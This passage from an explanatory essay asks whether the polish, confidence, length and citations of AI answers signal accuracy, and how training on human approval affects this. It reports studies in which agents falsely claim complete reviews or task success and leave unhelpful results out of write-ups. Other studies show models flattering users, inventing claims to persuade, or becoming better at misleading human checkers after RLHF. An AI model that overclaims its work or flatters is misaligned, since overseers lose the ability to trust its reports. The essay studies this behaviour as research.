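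The fourth step is probably the weakest. A cue can stay valid because it is hard to produce, but a cue that takes no effort may still be informative. A thermometer's reading takes no effort to produce, yet it is useful because the temperature causes it. If a model wrote less smoothly about subjects on which it had little training data, readers could learn something from its fluency, however easily it produced fluent text. Maynard argues that models write about such subjects with the same surface confidence as they write about anything else. If so, their confidence is like the 98 percent fluency in the worked example. But this is a claim about cue validity, which only measurements of real models can settle.

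Maynard doesn't claim that getting past vigilance is always harmful, since someone who can't afford a lawyer may benefit from fluent and accurate legal information. He expects the effect to be weaker when people have been warned that the system may be unreliable, or know that they are making an important decision. Repeated and obvious errors should also make people more sceptical, as should expertise in the subject or a habit of comparing the AI's answer with other sources. He excludes AI deliberately built to manipulate people.

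He also acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. The most striking study he cites, with nearly 77,000 participants, found that AI-written messages changed people's attitudes more than human-written ones did. But it measured short-term changes of opinion on particular topics, not whether people had stopped evaluating what they read.

### Are sophisticated users more exposed?

Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others. They use AI more, so they have more chances to be misled. They may check less because they are confident that they would notice a mistake. A skilled programmer might catch an invented function name but not notice that the AI has changed how they think about the whole problem. People who work with AI all day may come to treat its output as part of their own thinking. Sophisticated users may also be better at justifying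 whatever they already believe. Maynard cites research in which more numerate people were more politically polarised, apparently because they used their skill selectively to support their own side.

He concedes that the first of these reasons could also work in the opposite direction, because people who use AI more have more opportunities to learn its weaknesses. Karelaia and Hogarth's results don't concern AI, but they give some reason to doubt that expertise offers much protection. After allowing for differences between tasks, they found that experts were no more accurate than novices and did not weight the cues better, although they applied their rules more consistently. That consistency helps when the rule is good but makes judgments worse when the rule relies on a cue that has become misleading.

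### Can vigilance adapt?

A more serious objection to Maynard's hypothesis is that much of vigilance is learned. Maynard himself points out that people learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century. If evolution had fixed their responses to fluency, they might be stuck with them for thousands of years. People also start learning whom to trust early. Sperber and colleagues describe experiments in which three-year-olds preferred informants who had been accurate before.

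*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* distinguishes between two responses to the surface of a text. One is a fast reflex to treat fluency and confidence as signs of competence. The other is a learned idea of what a trustworthy source looks like, which can override the reflex. Someone with scientific training may take a suitable caveat as a sign of a careful author and become suspicious of a text that expresses equal confidence in everything. Even then, people tend to keep preferring the confident source until they see it make a mistake.

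So the objection shows that people could adapt, but not that they will. To adapt, they need to discover some of the errors and have a better cue to learn. Maynard leaves open whether AI output contains any such cue. If it doesn't, experience can improve readers' calibration but not their discrimination. Better calibration could still free them from a trap by helping them choose between two sources.

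### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Some animals escape a trap because the bad habitat fills up. Kokko and Sutherland (2001), in *Ecological traps in changing environments*, simulated animals choosing between two habitats after the better one had deteriorated. When that habitat's quality fell by 35 percent and the animals kept preferring it, more than half of the populations died out within 200 years, but none did when the animals switched their preference at once. Large populations were safer than small ones because once the preferred habitat was full, the remaining animals had to settle in the other, which was now better. A chatbot can serve any number of readers at once, so crowding won't push anyone towards a more accurate source.

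People are better off in other respects. Kokko and Sutherland's animals could learn only from their own breeding, by staying in a habitat after a success and leaving it after a failure. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, people used cues better when researchers told them how the cues related to the truth. They found no evidence that outcome feedback helped. But somebody first has to find out how the cues relate to the truth, and that information may be out of date once the developer releases a new version.

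People can also warn each other. Schlicker and colleagues propose that one person's assessment of a system becomes a cue for the next person, so a warning can reach many people who have never seen the system fail. Mistaken praise can spread the same way. If an editor recommends a tool and nine colleagues adopt it without checking, a newcomer sees ten people who seem to trust it, although only one of them has assessed it.

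The largest difference is that developers adjust AI systems to please the people who judge them. A parallel in nature is the *sensory trap*, in which one animal evolves a signal that exploits another's existing response. In one species of water mite, for example, males court by trembling their legs, and hunting females approach because the vibrations resemble those of prey.

If developers train models on what readers approve of, training may come to reward any cue that readers learn to trust. Suppose readers stop trusting smooth prose and start trusting caveats. A developer could then win their approval by training the model either to be honest about its uncertainty or to add caveats everywhere. Adding caveats everywhere is easier, and it would make caveats as worthless a cue as fluency. Sperber's argument suggests that, to prevent this, readers would have to catch and mark down enough unjustified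 caveats for honest ones to win more approval.

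## Whether polish, confidence and citations predict accuracy in current models

Maynard's argument depends on the claim that models write with the same polish and confidence whether they are right or wrong. Researchers can test this without human readers by giving a model questions with known answers, then comparing the accuracy of answers that have a certain cue with the accuracy of those that lack it. Most tests are designed to compare models rather than cues, so their results seldom include both figures, but some are detailed enough to calculate them.

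### Polish and length

There is no agreed way to measure how well a text reads, but Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They put 1,042 legal questions to 15 models that had no internet access. For the 737 questions that called for a written answer, they scored correctness and, separately, relevance, meaning how directly the answer responded to the question. Relevance helps an answer sound good to someone who doesn't know the law, though it is not the same as polish.

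Across individual answers, relevance was almost unrelated to correctness (correlation 0.08). Models with more relevant answers tended to be less correct (correlation −0.46), although with only 15 models this could be chance. No model averaged more than 0.45 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1.

Length is easier to count, but whether it predicts accuracy depends on which answers researchers compare. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests AI *agents*, systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a search engine. Models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (a correlation of about 0.7), but length itself was probably not the reason. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320, and much of the extra text was headings and background that the questions did not require.

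That correlation might help someone choose a model, but an overseer who already has an answer needs to know whether a model's long answers are right more often than its short ones. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) found that, on questions about images, they were right less often. The study sorted each model's answers by length into five equal groups. Across eleven open-weight models, 56 percent of answers in the shortest group were right, compared with 41 percent in the longest. Every model was less accurate in its longest group than in its shortest.

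Other tests give conflicting results on whether wrong answers are longer than right ones. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), a set of chemistry problems, the ten best models wrote much more when they failed. But *KAIO* (2025), a set of difficult Korean questions, found no detectable difference for most models, and GPT-5 wrote more when it was right. Its correct responses averaged 8,807 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its incorrect ones 5,532.

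A likely reason for the disagreement is that length partly reflects how hard a question is for the model, and models differ in how they handle hard questions. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) examined the reasoning that models write before answering mathematics problems. Very long reasoning was a much stronger sign of error in DeepSeek-R1 than in Qwen3-30B-Thinking. DeepSeek-R1 got 93 percent right when its reasoning was of medium length but 44 percent in the longest tenth of cases. Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84 percent right in its longest tenth, a few points below its best.

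The grading can also make longer answers look better than they are. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) awards points for each checklist item an answer covers. When the researchers asked two models for detailed answers instead of concise ones, the median answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro grew from about 506 characters to 1,905, and both models' scores rose. The longer answers had more chances to match the checklist, even though the models' medical knowledge hadn't changed.

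### Stated confidence

Researchers usually measure confidence by asking a model to give the probability that its answer is right. They then summarise how well these numbers match reality with the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To calculate it, they sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

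ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 95 percent confidence, of which 51 are right (85 percent), and 40 answers with 70 percent confidence, of which 30 are right (75 percent). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, where zero would be perfect.

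A low ECE does not make confidence a useful cue, because ECE measures calibration and an overseer looking for errors needs discrimination. A model that is 80 percent confident in every answer, like the editor with the summaries, can have an ECE of zero if 80 percent of its answers are right, but its confidence gives no help in finding the errors. If a model is instead right 80 percent of the time when it states 100 percent and 40 percent of the time when it states 60, its ECE is 0.2, but an overseer could use its stated confidence to find the answers that are much more likely to be wrong.

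Post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. OpenAI's 2023 technical report showed that the model's internal probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before this stage and less closely afterwards. Companies now often withhold these probabilities, so recent tests mostly rely on the confidence that a model states when asked.

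The stated confidence of some recent models is fairly well calibrated even after post-training. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having seen a particular place or object. Expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A person who answered the same questions with internet access, at one minute each, scored 0.053. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an ECE of 0.086, slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.6's, although Opus got fewer questions right. Because the 2023 test used a different measure and different questions, these figures do not show that post-training has stopped harming calibration.

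Overseers are most likely to accept an answer unchecked when the model is highly confident, so calibration at high confidence deserves separate attention. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models rated their confidence on tasks involving mathematical proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12, but at the highest confidence level the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Two models with the same ECE can therefore differ greatly in how far an overseer can trust them when they are most confident.

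Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gives counts that let readers compare confident answers directly with the rest. He tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, asking each question three times. In one condition the model received only the documents it needed, and in the other it had to find them in a larger collection.

| Model | Documents | Right when confidence was 90 or more | Right when confidence was lower |
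|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Only those needed | 102 of 123 (83%) | No such answers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full collection | 96 of 118 (81%) | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Only those needed | 92 of 97 (95%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full collection | 72 of 81 (89%) | 23 of 37 (62%) |
| GLM-5.3 | Only those needed | 91 of 98 (93%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |

Fable 5's confidence is a useful cue here, with a difference of about 26 points in both conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's is nearly useless, because it stated a confidence of 90 or more for almost every answer, including all 21 of its wrong answers in the easier condition. These figures are rough because there were so few questions. The automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong because of their phrasing, so the confident answers were probably somewhat more accurate than the table shows. When Sánchez provisionally regraded the answers,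 he still found many confident errors.

Confidence is less reliable when models work as agents. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on five sets of tasks with three methods of eliciting confidence. The model was overconfident in every case, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded only 22 percent of the time. Agents' estimates before starting a task also tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made by reviewing the finished work, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

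All these figures come from asking models to state their confidence as a number. Readers more often see confidence expressed in words, and a model whose numbers are informative may still write everything in the same assured tone. Sánchez reports that while he was preparing his paper, Fable 5 gave him accurate tables of results and three false statements about how the study worked, all in the same tone. He noticed the errors only because its account was inconsistent. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives similar examples from agents doing machine-learning research. One agent wrote that its work was "in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method. These cases show that confident wording can accompany serious errors, but not how often it does, so they can't establish how well such wording predicts accuracy.

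### Citations

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, does not support the claim, or supports the claim but is a poor source, such as a repealed law.

Researchers have studied invented sources most because they can search databases to check whether a source exists. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, models invented between 18 and 95 percent of their references. The range is so wide because the studies used different models and prompts, and several tested models that are now years old.

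In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models against three scholarly databases. None of the models gave citations unless asked, so the presence of a citation in that study was no evidence of how well the model knew the subject. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should I Trust This?* that links to sources have become a common design feature in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the presence of links can also reflect a choice by the company.

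The wording of a reference is more informative than its presence. Naser trained a simple program to recognise invented references from their text alone. Given one invented reference and one real one, it ranked the invented one as more suspicious about 88 percent of the time, or 83 percent when the references came from a model whose output it had not been trained on. The text therefore contains a usable signal, but a human reader may not notice it.

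A reference with mistakes in it may still point to a real paper. When models cite real papers, they usually get the title right, but they often get the volume and page numbers wrong and are worst at the DOI, the code that links to a paper online. An overseer who finds that a DOI doesn't work should search for the title before concluding that the paper doesn't exist. One researcher examined invented citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found that they had errors in several parts at once.

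Invented references also survive in work that people have put their names to. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections. References to nonexistent papers rose sharply after researchers began using language models widely, and the audit's conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932. That is about 0.13 percent of all the references audited, but the share among 2025 papers must be higher because the audit also covers earlier years. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) lists three conferences whose organisers have documented the problem, including NeurIPS 2025. Models may invent references more often than these figures suggest, because authors may have removed many of the invented references and wrote many of the papers without AI.

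It is harder to check whether a real source supports the claim, because someone has to read the source. In the Colombian study, only about half of the laws and other legal rules that models cited were correct. The rest were either the wrong rule or one that does not exist. The models had to cite from memory, so systems that can look up the law may do better, but retrieving real documents does not remove the problem. Manrique and colleagues cite earlier research which found that two commercial legal tools that search such documents, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, answered between 17 and 33 percent of questions incorrectly.

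*Composition, Not Conversation* tested models on images made of separate layers and required them to name the layers that supported their answers. The eleven open-weight models answered 59 percent of questions correctly, but gave both the right answer and the right evidence only 9 percent of the time. The published rates imply that their answers were right about 64 percent of the time when they cited exactly the right layers, and 58 percent of the time otherwise. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stronger model, the figures were about 91 and 85 percent. So even a citation that an overseer had checked and found correct would have been only a weak sign that the answer was right. Image layers are very different from web pages or journal articles, though, and a written source that states the answer outright should be much better evidence.

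The third failure, a poor source that does support the claim, is the hardest to count because people can disagree about which sources are good. Some of Sánchez's questions involve this failure. For example, to say whether a fund may buy a certain bond, a model had to find the version of the fund's rules in force on a particular date. A model could quote an older version accurately and still be wrong. But his results don't separate this error from others, so they don't show how often it occurs. Audits of invented references don't show this either, because they look for sources that don't exist, and an outdated source does.

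### Agents' reports of their own work

When an agent finishes a long task, it usually writes a report on what it did. An overseer who did not watch the work has to judge it largely by that report.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how far agents' reports of their own work can be trusted. They asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to say how they had chosen what to read. They then compared these reports with records of which files each agent had opened. The standard was lenient: a file counted as opened if the agent had seen one line found only in that file.

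Agents opened every file in 366 of 1,140 runs. In 409 runs they left at least one file unopened but claimed a complete review. In another 213 they did not mention the unopened files, and in 152 they admitted to them. At most 47 percent of the claims of a complete review were true, and that assumes agents made the claim in all 366 runs where they opened every file. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

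The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, while all the others together missed 45 percent. The reports were therefore of some use in judging the quality of the work, but mainly when the agent admitted a problem. The tasks may explain part of this difference, because agents admitted gaps more often when reviewing mathematical proofs, where the defects were also harder to spot. The five tasks were designed to be demanding, so these rates probably do not apply to simple ones.

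Reports were more accurate in *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents controlled simulated robot arms and then stated whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra was right in 54 of its 57 claims of success and 14 of its 15 claims of failure. Claude Opus 5, running on the benchmark's own software, was right in 36 of its 49 claims of success and all 14 of its claims of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which agents built other agents, also suggests that admissions of failure are more reliable than claims of success. Records of the work contradicted or failed to support nine of the final reports, all of which claimed that the job was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

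The difference between tasks may depend partly on how easily someone else can see the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AI customer-service agents. When they failed at airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, they falsely claimed success in 45 and 48 percent of cases. When they failed at telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was fixed, they did so in 3 percent. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the customer's ability to check made the difference.

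Some misleading reports describe a change accurately and then draw a false conclusion from it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69 percent of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated success. In one case, an agent raised the default number of search results in a program from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect there. An overseer who checked only whether the agent had made the change would have found nothing wrong.

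Omissions are even harder to notice. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a way of training language models that would match a recent human method they had never seen. Adjusted for the extra time it took, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

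Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had rerun nearly identical experiments, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and they recognised in their own records that this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups were not directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. This was one research problem, so it cannot show how often agents do this, but it shows that checking each sentence of a report may not be enough.

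### Which cues still carry information

The comparisons below come from different tasks and models, so the ranking they suggest is approximate.

| Cue | Right with the cue | Right without it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success rather than failure | 95% (GPT-6 Astra), 73% (Claude Opus 5) | 7%, 0% | *CodeActionBench* |
| Stated confidence of 90 or more, Claude Fable 5 | 89–95% | 62–69% | Sánchez |
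| Answer among the model's shortest rather than its longest | 56% | 41% | *Composition, Not Conversation* |
| Citation of exactly the right evidence | 64% (open-weight models), 91% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 58%, 85% | *Composition, Not Conversation* |

An agent's admission that it failed or left work unfinished is the most informative of these cues, and overseers can usually believe it. A claim of success may be equally reliable or much less so, depending on the model and the kind of task. Numerical confidence is the next most informative cue, but only for models that vary it, and overseers have to ask for it. Length is weaker because longer answers are more accurate from some models and less accurate from others. Relevance, the closest thing to polish that anyone has measured here, is the least informative.

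The value of a citation depends on whether the overseer checks it. If the reference turns out not to exist, that is a strong reason to distrust the claim it was meant to support. These studies don't show whether unchecked citations predict accuracy, because none of them compares the accuracy of ordinary chatbot answers with and without citations.

A cue's place in this ranking can stay the same while models become more accurate. Sánchez also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a set of simpler questions about charts. It answered 97 percent of these correctly, and 83 percent of the questions about financial documents when given only the documents it needed. Its average stated confidence was 97.9 on the charts and 98.5 on the documents. An overseer who accepted every answer would have made far fewer mistakes with the charts, but could not have told from the model's confidence which set was safer.

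## What models learn when they are trained on human approval

When a model's wording is a poor guide to its accuracy, training may be part of the reason. Developers train models to write answers that people rate highly, and people rate answers partly on features they can see without checking whether the answer is right.

### How ratings become a training target

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It works roughly as follows:

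1. A model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
2. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer.
3. The original model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

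The reward model learns only from people's choices. If raters miss an error, nothing in their choices marks that answer as wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which features this process strengthens. In an idealised version of the third step, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. They proved that under a gentle push, a feature becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it. Under a strong push, a few answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average. Truth plays no part in this condition, except where raters noticed it and rewarded it. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement with a user's false belief above correction, and these gaps shifted behaviour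 in every setup they tried.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and training can change how it words its answers but not which ones are right. At first it writes assertively in 60 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, so an assertive answer is right 82 percent of the time (42 in 51). Now suppose training rewards assertive wording enough to multiply its odds by 20. The model then writes assertively in 97 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones, and an assertive answer is right only 72 percent of the time. A reader who accepts only assertive answers now accepts 27 wrong ones instead of 9. The raters had good reason to prefer assertive answers at first, because assertiveness was a valid cue, but training on that preference made it much less informative.

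### What raters reward

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gave early evidence that raters favour assertive answers. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in text from several models, and another group rated its overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors had much less effect. The researchers then told the models to write either cautiously or with authority, without telling the raters. Judged against the researchers' own careful checks, crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive text than in the cautious text. Assertiveness correlated with quality ratings at 0.68, so a reward model trained on such ratings would probably favour assertive wording. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was also more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings, but the models differed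 in too many ways to show that RLHF was the cause.

Raters may also reward *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. To look for a cause, they analysed 15,000 human choices between pairs of answers. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

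Training on these preferences had mixed effects. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation for 95 percent of common misconceptions. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45 percent of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two kinds decreased when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be its only source.

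These models are now several generations old, and newer work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than people had feared. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement in three large collections of human choices. They subtracted how often people chose the less agreeable answer from how often people chose the more agreeable one.

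| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, though, people also strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, such as a poor justification for how someone had treated a friend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that if most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn from people's reasonable choices to favour agreement in general, even with users who are wrong. They analysed the choices without training a model on them, so they did not test whether this happens.

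Developers also use AI models in place of human raters, but this does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness. Its instructions for "social harmony" were to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. After training on instructions that emphasised these values, a small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent after training on instructions that favoured the opposite values. The researchers picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, so the typical effect is probably even smaller.

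Across 14 commercial models, the rate of inappropriate agreement on the same test ranged from 0.2 to 48 percent. Giving the model a short profile of the user raised the rate for all 14, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Developers can evidently avoid most of this behaviour, at least on this kind of test.

### Approval without accuracy

The most worrying possibility for an overseer is that training makes wrong answers harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing people's judgments of a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide whether it was right, with the story available. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with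 programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model based on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | Reward model based on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
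| Programming | Two simple automatic tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three versions, while true accuracy barely changed. People made at least as much effort after RLHF, using the full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the programs. The model's arguments had become more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its faulty programs had become harder to read and less likely to contain the mistakes people usually look for.

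Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind the story experiment. During training, the software cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed at around 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

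The replication covered only one of the three versions and left out the human study, so nobody knows how many wrong answers people would accept from the corrected model. Wen and colleagues told the replicators that the limited information was intentional, because real raters often can't check everything either, but the published paper does not mention this. The story experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when neither the model nor its grader can find out the truth, but poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is better supported, although the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

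A more recent experiment rewarded persuasion directly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded for raising a juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Against a sceptical juror, the models invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 steps. Honest logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from invented claims.

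The juror was an AI model, so these results do not show that people would have believed the invented claims. As training went on, the invented claims also became easier for the same model to spot when it was asked to check them against the evidence. A person with the evidence at hand might have caught many of them. However, the trained models became worse at recognising invented claims, so asking a model whether its own claim is true may become less useful after this kind of training.

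### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

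The update had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and because the company had made several changes at once, we can't tell from it how much the clicks contributed.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI went ahead because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured much the same thing the new reward encouraged, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's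 instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat it as a reason to delay.

### Selection on the cue itself

Most ecological traps arise by accident. Asphalt attracts mayflies, but engineers did not choose it for that reason, and roads do not become more attractive to mayflies each year. RLHF, by contrast, selects for whatever attracts raters, so it is closer to a sensory trap such as the male water mite's prey-like trembling.

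Some animals have partly escaped sensory traps. In certain freshwater fish, males have a yellow band on the tail that looks like the insect larvae females eat. In species where the band is most conspicuous, females are less likely to treat it as food but still find it attractive in a mate. Selection seems to have separated the two responses. A signal that began as exploitation can also become reliable. Male Iberian rock lizards attract females with a compound also found in the lizards' prey, and only well-fed males can spare much of it, so the scent is some evidence of a male's condition.

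Assertive wording could become informative in a similar way if developers penalised confident errors more than cautious ones during training. To do that, someone has to know which answers are wrong. Raters are also under less pressure to improve than female fish, because they may not suffer the consequences of their own mistakes.

### Training on checkable outcomes

Developers can avoid some of this pressure by rewarding answers that pass an objective check, such as tests for a program or a proof checker for mathematics. In the example of the 100 questions, rewarding only correctness would not change the model's wording, because an assertive and a plain version of the same answer would earn the same score, so assertiveness would remain as useful a cue as before. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy improved, and the models misled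 people far less often when they were wrong.

The check has to be thorough, though. The reward in the main programming experiment was also an automatic check, but it used only the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people had judged programs in a pilot study. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests, including new ones that raters wrote themselves. In one case, a faulty program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27 percent of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent.

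The answers to many requests, such as requests for advice about a quarrel, can't be checked objectively. OpenAI's account of its training in 2025 lists correctness as one of several things the company considers, alongside helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Approval can also influence which model people get after training. Shapira and colleagues proved that picking the highest-scoring of several answers strengthens the features that the score favours, much as training does. By the same reasoning, a company that builds several versions of a model and releases the one users like best will tend to favour whatever pleases users, even if it trained every version only on checkable outcomes.

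## Experiments on fluency, length and stated confidence

Audits of models measure cue validity. To measure cue use, researchers vary the cue, keep the answer the same and check whether people's judgments change. Robertson and colleagues did much the same with flies when they changed the shade of a tray but not the oil in it. Psychologists ran such experiments on people decades before chatbots existed, using single statements and human speakers.

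### Statements that are easy to process

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which someone takes in information. It is the reader's experience rather than a property of the text, although clear prose tends to produce it. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews the evidence that people are more likely to believe what they process easily. In a 1977 experiment, people rated forty statements for truth. In a later session, they rated a set of forty, half of which they had already heard, and judged the repeated statements more likely to be true than the new ones.

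Other things that make a statement easier to process have a similar effect. People more often accepted claims such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the letters contrasted strongly with the background, and they found sayings more believable when they rhymed. The effect is especially strong when the ease is unexpected, such as when an easy statement follows several harder ones. A clear answer to a question about tax law might surprise a reader in the same way, but these experiments used single sentences and did not test answers of that kind.

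Knowing the subject might be expected to protect people. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew better. Their explanation was that fluency comes first, and people draw on what they know only when a statement doesn't feel fluent. Alternatively, people might search their memory first and fall back on fluency when they find nothing. The two accounts give different chances that someone will call a false statement true:

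fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

knowledge first: (1 − K) × (F + (1 − F) × G)

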